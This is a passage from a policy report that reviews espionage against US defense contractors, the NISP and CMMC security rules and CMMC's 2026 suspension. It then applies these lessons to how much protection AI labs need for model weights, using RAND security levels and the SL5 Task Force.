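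Boeing denied that anyone had broken into its networks, according to SC Magazine's *The long and winding road*. That denial is hard to reconcile with Su's guilty plea, in which he admitted conspiring to break into computers at Boeing and elsewhere. Investigators never worked out which company had lost some of the other files, because several companies held copies.

Sciutto reports that the group had unrestricted access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion. The FBI then traced the hackers through computers in several countries, and Canadian police arrested Su in the summer of 2014. He received 46 months in prison, while the two officers remained in China.

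### RSA's login tokens

Many companies protect remote logins with a second step besides the password. In 2011, a common choice was SecurID, a small device made by the security company RSA that displays a new number every 30 to 60 seconds. The device calculates each number from a secret value called a seed, and the employer's login server uses the same seed to check the number. Anyone with a copy of the seeds can calculate the numbers too, and then needs only an employee's username and password to log in.

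On March 3, 2011, someone emailed a few RSA employees a spreadsheet titled "2011 Recruitment plan". The sender posed as a recruiting website, according to F-Secure, a Finnish security company that later found the email. RSA's filter moved it to the junk folder, but one employee was curious enough to retrieve and open it, as iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA* recounts. The spreadsheet exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash and gave the attackers control of the computer, from which they worked their way to the seeds.

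RSA detected the attackers while they were still in its network. According to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, one of its analysts followed them for days and almost caught up, but they got away with the data. The theft meant that the attackers might be able to copy the second login step RSA's customers relied on. Investigators later tied the attackers to China's military.

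### How Lockheed Martin stopped an intruder

Lockheed Martin was one of those customers. On June 2, RSA confirmed that attackers had used data stolen from RSA in an attempted attack on Lockheed, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011).

According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, the attackers first broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers. They then logged in to Lockheed's network with a business partner's valid username, password and token code.

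Lockheed Martin's security staff noticed that the supposed partner kept trying to open things unrelated to the partner's work, failed repeatedly, and began gathering data in stages. "We thought at first it was a new person in the department", Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, recalled in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His team watched the intruders to learn what they were after, then shut them out before they could remove anything sensitive.

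Lockheed had built its defense on the assumption that some attackers would get in. It divided an attack into seven steps, which it called the kill chain. The attackers study the target, prepare a weapon, deliver it, exploit a flaw, install their software, take control of the machine and finally take the data. A defender who blocks any one step stops the theft. Lockheed put much of its effort into blocking the last step, because Adegbite thought that keeping every intruder out would cost too much. Even users with a valid login could open only the files their work required. This limited what intruders could steal, and their failed attempts to open other files revealed their presence.

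QinetiQ had treated each sign of trouble separately, whereas Lockheed's analysts compared attacks over the years to learn how particular groups worked, including when they took holidays. The analysts then planned around the times when each group was usually active.

This account comes entirely from Lockheed, and no outside investigator has published a review. A week after the attack, the company said that its team had detected the intrusion "almost immediately" and that no customer, program or employee data was compromised (Lockheed Martin, 2011). Two years later, Adegbite said, "We almost missed it." The intruders made detection easier by impersonating someone whose job was unrelated to the data they wanted. Impersonating an engineer on the right project would have set off fewer alarms.

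Lockheed, which had 123,000 employees in 60 countries, spent millions of dollars on its defense system. Adegbite said the system made sense only for companies that expect attackers of this kind. Frontier AI labs now have good reason to expect them.

### A Navy contractor in 2018

In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of files from a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. The files included sensor data, information on submarine cryptographic systems and material on Sea Dragon, a project to put a supersonic anti-ship missile on submarines. The Washington Post first reported the theft that June. Investigators told the newspaper that the hackers worked for a branch of China's Ministry of State Security in Guangdong province, according to SecurityWeek.

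The Navy contractor had kept the stolen data on an unclassified network. Each piece was unclassified on its own, but together they might have qualified as classified, according to HotHardware's *Chinese Hack US Navy Contractor And Steal Secret Weapons Program Data*. A Navy spokesman said that contractors must report such incidents and that this one had been reported (Defense News, 2018). The Navy did not name the company, and published accounts do not explain how the hackers got in.

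Even a large theft can also be hard to notice. Spread evenly over the two months, 614 gigabytes comes to about one megabit per second, less than many video calls use. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about three months, much less time than the hackers had at QinetiQ and Boeing.

### Several groups in one network

*Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022) is the most detailed official account of a break-in at a defense contractor. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defense, published the advisory with the FBI and the NSA. The agencies concluded that several hacking groups resembling state-backed ones had probably been in the company's network, some of them for a long time. They did not name the company or any country.

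Some of the hackers got into the company's email server by mid-January 2021, though CISA could not determine how. Within four hours they were searching mailboxes, and they soon had access to an administrator's account. In February they returned and copied contract documents from shared folders, packing them into files of about three megabytes each.

In early March, hackers exploited four flaws in Microsoft's email server software to plant 17 small programs that let them get back in later. Microsoft released fixes for those flaws on March 2, so either the hackers broke in before then or the contractor was slow to install the updates. From late July to mid-October, the hackers used a custom-built program to copy the remaining sensitive files to a Microsoft cloud storage folder. Traffic to such a widely used service is unlikely to look suspicious.

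Much of the rest required no special skill. The hackers logged in with a former employee's account that nobody had shut off. They also took over an account the company had set up for its multifunction printers and gave it permission to read other people's email, which a printer doesn't need. A routine review of accounts could have caught both problems.

CISA began work on the case in November 2021, about ten months after the earliest known access. The hackers kept some access until mid-January 2022, probably by using valid passwords. CISA mainly recommended requiring a second login step for every account, separating network segments by role, installing updates promptly and regularly checking how people use their accounts.

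### Insiders

Chi Mak worked on ship propulsion as an engineer at Power Paragon, a naval contractor in California. Contacts in China told him which information about naval systems to collect, according to Marine Link's *Engineer Sentenced For Trying To Steal Navy Secrets* (2008). In late 2005, FBI agents who were investigating Mak stopped his brother and sister-in-law on their way to China with encrypted disks, then arrested Mak.

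An investigator testified that Mak had admitted passing on information since 1983, which Mak denied. A jury convicted him in 2007, and the judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison, or more than 24 years. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008) quotes the judge as saying that "we will never know the full extent" of the damage.

The investigation of Mak led the FBI to Dongfan Chung, who had joined the aerospace company Rockwell in 1973 and moved to Boeing when Boeing bought Rockwell's space business in 1996. Chung held a Secret clearance. He retired in 2002, but Boeing brought him back as a contractor from 2003 until September 2006. He had been in contact with Chinese officials since 1979, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Chung*.

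Agents searching Chung's trash found Boeing documents hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. Messina recounts in *U.S. v. Chung* that they also found more than 300,000 pages from Boeing and Rockwell under his house. Spread over 30 years, that is about 40 pages per working day, few enough to fit in a briefcase. The papers covered the space shuttle, the C-17 and the Delta IV rocket.

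A judge convicted Chung of economic espionage in 2009 and sentenced him to 188 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011). The same charge failed against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. It succeeded against Chung largely because he had decades of letters to and from Chinese officials, from which the court could infer whom he meant to help.

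In a more recent case, Peter Williams, an Australian, stole from Trenchant, a unit he had run at the American contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of such tools, which the company sold only to the US government and close allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer and had promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. US prosecutors said he had used his access to the company's secure network over about three years. Tighter rules for ordinary employees would have done little to stop him, because he ran the unit.

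### The cases side by side

| Case | Way in | Time undetected | What the thieves took | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 program, reported 2009 | Weaknesses in two or three contractors' networks | Unclear; inside since at least 2007 | Several terabytes on design and electronics | Not public |
| QinetiQ North America, 2007 to 2010 | First entry unclear | Unclear before the 2007 warning; about three more years inside | About 20 gigabytes on drones, robots and other projects | A Navy investigator working on another case |
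| Boeing and others (Su Bin), 2008 to 2014 | Emails with forged senders | About three years at Boeing | C-17 files, 65 gigabytes by the hackers' count; F-22 and F-35 documents | Unclear; the FBI traced the group |
| RSA, 2011 | An infected spreadsheet and a zero-day in Flash | Two weeks at most | Data on SecurID tokens | RSA's own staff |
| Lockheed Martin, 2011 | A partner's valid login and token code | Very short, by the company's account | Nothing sensitive, by the company's account | Lockheed's own staff |
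| Navy undersea-warfare contractor, 2018 | Not public | Not public | 614 gigabytes, including Sea Dragon data | Not public; the Navy received a report |
| Unnamed contractor in CISA's advisory, 2021 to 2022 | First entry unknown; later software flaws and valid accounts | About ten months | Emails and contract documents | Not public |
| Chi Mak, Power Paragon, arrested 2005 | An employee's own access | Disputed; up to 22 years | Naval technology | The FBI and Navy investigators |
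| Dongfan Chung, Boeing, until 2006 | An employee's own access | About 27 years | Documents on the space shuttle, C-17 and Delta IV | The FBI, through the Mak case |
| Peter Williams, L3Harris, 2022 to 2025 | An executive's own access | About three years | At least eight components of hacking tools | Not stated when he pleaded guilty |

### Patterns, and the cases nobody found

This list includes only thefts that were discovered and became public. The former FBI official whom Sciutto interviewed guessed that the bureau knew of 10 percent or less of intrusions like Su's. Nobody can check that guess, but the missing cases probably differ from the known ones, which affects each pattern differently.

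Ordinary weaknesses turn up far more often than exotic ones. Boeing's attackers used a deceptive email, and those in CISA's advisory used old accounts and valid passwords. Even at RSA, where the attackers used a zero-day, an employee had to retrieve an email from the junk folder for the attack to work. In 2017, an Australian official described the theft of export-controlled F-35 data from a subcontractor with about 50 employees and one IT worker (see also Fortune, 2017). Some of the subcontractor's systems still had their default passwords.

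Some thieves get software by asking for it under a false identity. In April 2026, NASA's inspector general publicized the case of Song Wu, a Chinese engineer whom US prosecutors accuse of posing as researchers' colleagues to get aerospace software. According to AI Shield Daily (2026), he did this for about five years without exploiting a software flaw.

The known cases probably overstate how common such weaknesses are, because careful attackers with rare tools are harder to catch. In three of the seven network intrusions in the table, it is unclear how the attackers first got in. But the cases show that a state can steal a great deal without rare tools, and it has no reason to risk exposing a valuable zero-day exploit when a forged email would work.

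Attackers also often reach a large company through a smaller one. They entered the F-35 program through its contractors' networks and Lockheed's network through a supplier. Su's tiny firm gave him an excuse to ask questions at bigger ones. Attackers can get a contractor's technology from its foreign partners too. In 2012, hackers used deceptive emails to break into Israel Aerospace Industries, and a security researcher told Krebs on Security (2014) that much of the missile technology exposed there had come from Boeing and other American contractors.

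The record probably understates how often small suppliers lose data, because a firm with one IT worker is less likely to notice an intruder than Lockheed is. Securing suppliers would not be enough to keep large companies safe, since Su's hackers targeted Boeing's own employees directly. An AI lab's suppliers could also be weak points, including its cloud providers, software vendors and the firms that supply its training data.

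Much of what the thieves wanted was on unclassified networks. Kidwell notes that much of the C-17 material was neither classified nor export-controlled, but that the collection as a whole would help China copy aircraft parts. A contractor that assesses each file separately can miss the value of the collection. An AI lab could make the same mistake with research notes that reveal little individually but together reveal a whole training method.

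This pattern is probably overstated, because governments have strong reasons to keep quiet about break-ins to classified networks. Still, the F-35 spies reportedly failed to reach the computers that had no internet connection, which suggests isolation makes theft harder. Isolation did not stop Williams, who had authorized access to his company's secure network.

The evidence that outsiders discover most intrusions is weaker than the evidence for the other patterns. It is reasonably clear who noticed in only five of the ten cases in the table. Outsiders noticed in three of them, including two insider cases, and the companies' own staff noticed at RSA and Lockheed. Outsiders who know of an attack may also not warn the target. The Christian Science Monitor's *US reexamines cybersecurity after Russian hack* reports that when reporters contacted 31 targets of a Russian campaign against people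 in sensitive defense and technology jobs, only one had received a warning from US officials. The FBI had known about the hackers' emails for more than a year.

Publicity distorts this pattern because it leaves out many of the intrusions that companies catch themselves and all of those that nobody finds. Suppose hackers break into 100 contractors. The companies catch 20 of the intrusions but publicize only two, outsiders find another ten that all become public, and nobody finds the remaining 70. The public sees 12 cases, ten of them discovered by outsiders, and concludes that companies hardly ever catch anyone. In fact, the companies caught twice as many intrusions as outsiders did, though they missed 80 of the 100.

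## What security rules did for defense contractors

The US government has two sets of rules for the sensitive information that contractors hold. Government inspectors decide which companies may hold classified information and return to check how they protect it. A contract clause sets the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and for years the government mostly took contractors' word that they were following them. Most of the known network thefts from contractors were of unclassified data.

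### Classified information

Contractors that handle classified information come under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in 1993. To join, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's judgment that it can trust the company with secrets. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns, finances and runs it. If foreign owners have too much influence, the company may have to put US citizens with clearances in charge of the classified work. Senior managers need clearances too, and the company must appoint a security officer and run a program to detect insider threats.

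Each employee who needs access to classified information fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past jobs, and investigators check the answers. The government used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, which means automated checks of criminal, financial and other records.

The agency must also authorize the computers that hold classified files. Inspectors visit the company to rate its security, and a company that fails badly can lose its clearance and all the work that depends on it. Government inspection is practical partly because the program is fairly small, with somewhat more than 10,000 cleared facilities.

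### Controlled unclassified information

About 200,000 companies supply the Department of Defense, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Roughly three quarters of them are small businesses. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) must follow clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to federal purchasing rules. The clause requires them to protect the information, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle it.

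The clause's protection requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department has required contractors to meet the standard's 110 requirements since 2016, and gave them until the end of 2017 to do so. Some are technical, such as installing updates, and others concern paperwork, training or locked doors.

The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits assessors for the department, had to meet the standard itself. It found the second login step the most useful requirement, followed by limits on what each account can access, activity logs and prompt software updates. Federal investigators recommended similar measures after the 2021 break-in at an unnamed contractor. The standard therefore covers many of the weaknesses that thieves have used.

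| | Classified information | CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | National Industrial Security Program | DFARS 252.204-7012 and NIST SP 800-171 |
| Who may see it | People with a clearance and a work-related need | People with a work-related need; normally no clearance |
| Where contractors keep it | Approved rooms and networks with no internet connection | Business networks that meet the standard |
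| Who checks | Government inspectors, before the work starts and afterwards | Mostly the contractor itself |
| Main penalty | Loss of the facility clearance | Loss of contracts, or a lawsuit for false claims |

The standard protected less well against states than its length suggests. NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, specifically to counter advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. The department planned to make 24 of the supplement's 35 requirements mandatory, but only for companies with the most critical CUI.

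### What audits found

From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and file the result with the department. A perfect score is 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points depending on its importance, so a company that meets none of them scores −203.

Auditors had already found reasons to doubt contractors' claims that they followed the security rules. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not follow the rules consistently. Some had weak passwords, no multifactor authentication or unfixed known flaws. In 2023, the inspector general summarized five audits from the previous five years, which had found the same weaknesses repeatedly. According to GAO, the 2019 audit led the department to plan outside checks.

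Some of the best evidence on the scores comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. In March 2025, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle one of these suits. It had given itself a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it hired calculated a score of −142 in 2022, but the company corrected its filing only after the government subpoenaed it.

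Larger institutions have settled too. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million over a development network that Raytheon had used for 29 defense contracts. That September, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. The government alleged that the corporation had filed a security score of 98 for a campus-wide network that did not exist, and that a lab working on cyber defense lacked antivirus software.

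Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over alleged security failures on two Navy contracts. Government assessors had given the company a score of −170, 33 points above the lowest possible. The failures allegedly lasted from May 2021 to March 2025.

These cases show that a contractor could report a nearly perfect score, or hold defense contracts for years with hardly any of the protections in place, before anyone acted. They don't show how common false scores are, because the government pursues companies where it has a whistleblower or other strong evidence. Many of those companies also settle without admitting liability.

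Contractors can also give themselves high scores without lying. The Cyber AB wrote that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a gap may be reporting their own failure to their boss. The Cyber AB's role depends on outside assessment, which gives it an interest in promoting it, but here it was admitting its own weakness. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys that found a similar gap between what contractors believed about their security and what they could demonstrate. Both surveys came from companies that sell security products or services to contractors.

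### The rise and suspension of outside certification

The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to stop relying on self-assessment for sensitive work. For most companies, the program required proof of existing protections and added almost no new ones. After industry complaints, the department simplified it to three levels. A company that handled defense-related CUI would need an outside assessor to confirm that it met the 110 requirements every three years. Government assessors would check the few companies with the most critical information.

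CMMC did not enter contracts until November 10, 2025, and the Defense Department planned to phase it in over three years. On July 13, 2026, four months before outside certification was due to become a general contract condition, the department suspended the rest of the rollout. The Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the program's costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work.

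| Phase | Planned start | What it introduced | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments as a condition for new contracts | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside certification for defense-related CUI | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment for the most critical CUI | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC terms in all relevant contracts | Suspended |

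The suspension did more than delay outside certification. Officials ordered staff to remove it from open bids, and from existing contracts at the next renewal or routine change, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. The contract clause and the 110 requirements still apply, but the department enforces them through self-assessments and a limited number of government reviews. It has therefore gone back to relying mainly on self-assessment, which failed before.

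A task force had 60 days to review the program. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that it received more than 1,100 responses and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. The respondents were companies that chose to write in, and many had money at stake. In late October, the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

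By mid-August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates from outside assessors, according to The Cyber AB. An estimated 118,000 need one under the original plan, according to a press release on Business Wire, so fewer than 2 percent had it. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* reports that June was a record month, with 279 new certificates. Even at that pace, certifying the remaining companies would take about 35 years. Because each certificate lasts three years, that pace would never produce more than about 10,000 valid certificates at once.

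Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, used a similar comparison to justify the suspension. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* quotes her as saying that "the math just simply doesn't math", with more than 100,000 companies in line and only around 100 approved assessors. Those assessors are firms, and the Cyber AB counted more than 110 of them in August, along with over 1,100 certified individuals. The November change was also less abrupt than it sounded, because the requirement could start to appear in new contracts then but did not apply to every existing supplier at once.

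Companies that sell CMMC services explain the low numbers differently. Summit 7, for example, argues that assessors have time to spare and that contractors aren't ready for assessment because they never fully applied the rules. The shortage of assessors and the contractors' lack of readiness are probably both real problems. If most contractors had met the 110 requirements in 2017, as the rules required, many more could have sought a certificate early, and the shortage of assessors would have become obvious sooner.

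In March 2026, GAO reported that the Defense Department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials said they could waive the certification requirement if necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, then suspended outside certification four months later.

Some large contractors haven't waited for the government. Secureframe reports that L3Harris's missile business told suppliers in April to prove by July 30 that they were certified, and that Lockheed Martin exempts suppliers with Level 2 status from a separate risk survey, though Lockheed also accepts self-assessment. In an October survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, most respondents had Level 2 certification or were working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC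 Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

### What certification costs

The department published its own estimates with the 2024 rule that established the current program. They cover preparing for and undergoing an assessment, and confirming compliance in the years between assessments.

| CMMC level | Information | Who assesses | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: 15 requirements | Basic contract information | The company, every year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
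| Level 2: 110 requirements | Less sensitive CUI | The company, every three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2: 110 requirements | Defense-related CUI | An outside firm, every three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3: 24 more requirements | The most critical CUI | The government, every three years | About $10,000 on top of Level 2 | About $41,000 on top of Level 2 |

These figures leave out most of the expense. For Levels 1 and 2, the department excluded the cost of the protections themselves, reasoning that contractors already had to have them. It included that cost for Level 3, which is designed with state attackers in mind, because the extra requirements were new. It estimated that the Level 3 protections would cost a small company $2.7 million initially and about $490,000 a year, and a larger one $21.1 million initially and about $4.1 million a year, far more than the assessment.

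The federal Small Business Administration produced much higher estimates for Level 2. It put the cost at about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment, Secureframe reports. The difference of about $205,000 is roughly twice the department's estimate for a small company's outside assessment. A company is unlikely to spend $388,600 on grading itself, so most of that money presumably goes to software, staff and outside help to meet the 110 requirements. If so, suspending outside certification saves a small contractor that follows the rules only about a third of the total.

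Alternatively, companies may skip the work too, now that nobody from outside is likely to check. They would then save much more, but the government would get less of the security its contracts require.

Besides the cost, many contractors complain that the government does not mark CUI consistently, so they can't tell what they have to protect. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office called this the "most frequently cited concern" among small firms. Large contractors are also unsure, so they impose the full requirements on subcontractors that may never receive any CUI. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, wanted the department to carry out the program better, not postpone or weaken it.

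Another complaint is about paperwork. A full assessment examines 320 points, and The Cyber AB said that much of the documentation it had to write did little for its security. Its largest expenses included an outside company to run its systems and a special Microsoft cloud service for government data. Universities that do defense research want more flexible rules, according to their technology association (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

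The Cyber AB defends the program by pointing out that about 80 percent of the approved assessment firms are small businesses that had to meet the same 110 requirements. This shows that small companies can comply, though a machine shop may find it harder than a firm that specializes in cybersecurity, and The Cyber AB concedes that even some would-be assessors failed. Unlike the assessment firms, defense contractors can charge some of the cost back to the government through their contracts.

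A Senate bill would give small companies grants of up to $100,000 each for Level 2 assessments. Its $50 million budget would cover 500 grants of the maximum size.

### Whether the rules reduced theft

No public study shows whether contractors lost less data because of these rules. GAO graded the department's plans for CMMC, and the inspector general checked whether companies had protections in place, but neither measured theft. Thefts continued. Hackers took the Sea Dragon missile files from a Navy contractor in January and February 2018, just after the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements. US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign states were still targeting contractors. On the day the department suspended outside certification, the NSA and its partners warned that Russian hackers were attacking poorly configured routers at defense companies.

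We can't tell from that record whether the requirements work, because so many contractors were not following them. The unnamed contractor hacked in 2021 had a forgotten employee account and a printer account with more access than it needed. Both broke basic access rules, regardless of what the company had reported about its compliance. Its losses are evidence that self-reporting doesn't make companies apply the controls, but not much evidence of how well the controls would have worked.

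Counts of reported incidents would not reliably show whether the rules reduced intrusions. The rules require better logs and faster reporting, so companies that follow them will notice and report more of the intrusions they suffer. A careful contractor that suffers four intrusions, then detects and reports three, would report three times as many as a careless one that suffers ten and detects one. A fair test would have investigators search a random sample of certified and uncertified companies equally hard for signs of past intrusions. Nobody has published such a test, and the small number of certified companies would make one difficult for now.

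For now, the closest thing to a comparison is between classified and unclassified networks, and the best single example is the F-35 thefts. The same spies targeted the same plane at the same time, and they reportedly got into the connected computers but not the isolated ones. This is only one case, and the account relies on unnamed officials.

The wider record supports the same conclusion, but it is less reliable than it seems because officials keep classified losses secret. Classified networks also differ from ordinary ones in several ways: they are isolated, fewer people can use them, the government has investigated those people, and inspectors visit. If thieves steal less from them, any or all of these differences could be the reason.

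Vetting has limits. Dongfan Chung held a Secret clearance while he collected Boeing documents for China. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii when he copied the agency's files in 2013. A background check covers a person's past and present, but some people turn against their employer years later, as Snowden apparently did.

### The 2008 infection of classified networks

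Isolation has limits too. In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put a malicious program on the drive. By his account, the program got onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems.

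The program, known as Agent.btz, could spread without an internet connection. It copied itself from infected computers onto any flash drive that someone plugged in, and people carried those drives between networks. In November 2008 the military banned flash drives on its networks. The cleanup took more than a year.

Getting into a network is easier than getting data out of it, though. The Agent.btz malware tried to contact its makers for instructions, which it could not do directly from a computer with no outside connection. It could have stolen a classified file only if someone carried the file out on a drive and plugged that drive into a connected computer. There is no public proof that this happened, although Lynn called the episode the most significant breach of US military computers up to then. The air gap therefore made theft slower and less certain, but it protected the network only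 as long as people controlled what they carried across it, and they still had to carry some things across because people on isolated networks need updates and new data.

### Extending the rules to AI

Congress has started to apply this system to AI. Section 1513 of the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, took effect on December 18, 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It orders the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI systems it acquires, weighing the cost of each requirement against its benefit. The department must then write the framework into its contract rules and CMMC, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

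A companion provision, section 1512, covers AI security inside the department. It called for a policy within 180 days and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

Section 1513 remains law, but no finished framework appears to be public as of early December 2026. With CMMC suspended, the framework also lacks a working system of outside checks. The department could put AI requirements into contracts and let companies assess themselves, but that would repeat the arrangement that produced MORSECORP's score of 104. Building a new system of checks could take years. Congress ordered the department to create a framework like CMMC in December 2019, and the requirements entered contracts almost six years later. On the same schedule, an AI framework would take effect in late 2031.

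Section 1513 is also limited to AI that the department acquires, so a lab that sells the department nothing would have no duties under it. The existing CUI rules don't fill that gap, because they don't normally cover a lab's own weights.

The next defense act may not change this. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 on July 22, 2026, eight days after the Senate's stalled in a procedural vote, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models quickly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but neither is a clear successor to section 1513.

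## How much protection a lab needs

Defense contractors must meet a list of 110 requirements, while AI labs mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their weights and methods. A lab can look up on RAND's scale what it would take to stop a given attacker, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave each lab to judge which assets deserve the effort.

### Choosing a level

A lab can make that judgment in four steps, separately for each asset:

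1. Name the asset. A model on sale, a stronger unreleased model and a training method need separate answers.
2. Name the most capable attacker likely to go after it, on the scale from OC1 to OC5.
3. Estimate the harm if that attacker gets it, compared with what the attacker could already buy or download.
4. Estimate how long the asset will stay valuable.

The attacker's grade gives a starting level, so an asset that attracts OC4 operations starts at SL4. The harm and the asset's lifetime then help the lab decide whether to pay for that level or knowingly accept a lower one. Here is how the steps might come out for three typical assets:

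| | Released model | Unreleased stronger model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Criminals, insiders and routine state operations (OC3 to OC4) | Leading states (OC4, rising to OC5 if the model can do AI research) | Rivals and states with chips and engineers (OC3 to OC4) |
| Harm if stolen | The thief can run it without restrictions | The thief gets abilities that nobody else outside the lab has | The thief's later models become cheaper or better |
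| How long it stays valuable | Months | Until release, plus the months that others need to catch up | Weeks to years |
| Level | SL3, or SL4 if it has dangerous abilities that freely available models lack | SL4 now, SL5 once that exists | ISL2 or ISL3 for most, ISL4 for a few |

A released model loses its value quickly, but the lab can't relax its security, because by then it has a newer model to protect.

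For the unreleased model, the procedure can lead to SL5, a level of protection that doesn't exist yet. A lab in that position can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them or postpone training. If it does none of these, it accepts the risk of theft by a determined state.

How long a training method stays valuable as a secret depends on when rivals would find it themselves. At the average pace of progress between 2012 and 2023, a method that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months. If rivals would discover it within two months, stealing it gains them at most two months. A lab that chooses ISL4 for a method also can't leave the resulting model's weights at SL2, because they may reveal the method.

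People who follow these steps still disagree, mostly about how capable the attacker will be and how much harm a theft would do.

### The case for having SL5 ready

In 2025, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government lead a two- to three-year effort to make SL5 possible. The effort would develop the secure hardware, buildings and staff vetting in advance, so that labs or the government could use them once a model became critical to national security. Nevo did not ask labs to adopt SL5 immediately.

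Nevo argues that labs won't protect themselves well enough on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, the lab's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A lab also risks falling behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is working on such an option. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse every part of it.

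The task force focuses mainly on labs whose models can do most of the work of AI research. At that stage, Thiergart and colleagues argue, a model is worth more as a researcher inside the lab than as a product. A state that stole it would gain something like a research staff, so it would have reason to make the theft a top priority. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The buildings and chip security features needed to protect such a model take years to develop, so a lab that starts on them only once it has the model will be too late.

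Even the task force's schedule may be too slow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does unless something changes.

Strong security could also help governments that want to limit AI by treaty. Inspectors would have to monitor every copy of a model to know how it is used, so one stolen copy running in secret would defeat the inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes keeping the weights in a few data centers, with security that the other side can verify.

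Much of this case depends on a forecast. Nobody has publicly documented an OC5 operation against an AI lab, though one could have gone unnoticed. Another weakness is that the switch-on takes six months, so a lab that waits for a breakthrough before deciding will have its most valuable model at a lower security level during that time. To protect the model from the start, the lab has to begin before it knows the model will succeed.

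### The case for stopping at SL3 or SL4

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both aim lower in their published policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that could help someone with a basic science education make a known chemical or biological weapon. It recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could replace either one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind or the lab's whole research staff. Google DeepMind has adopted "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this level as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

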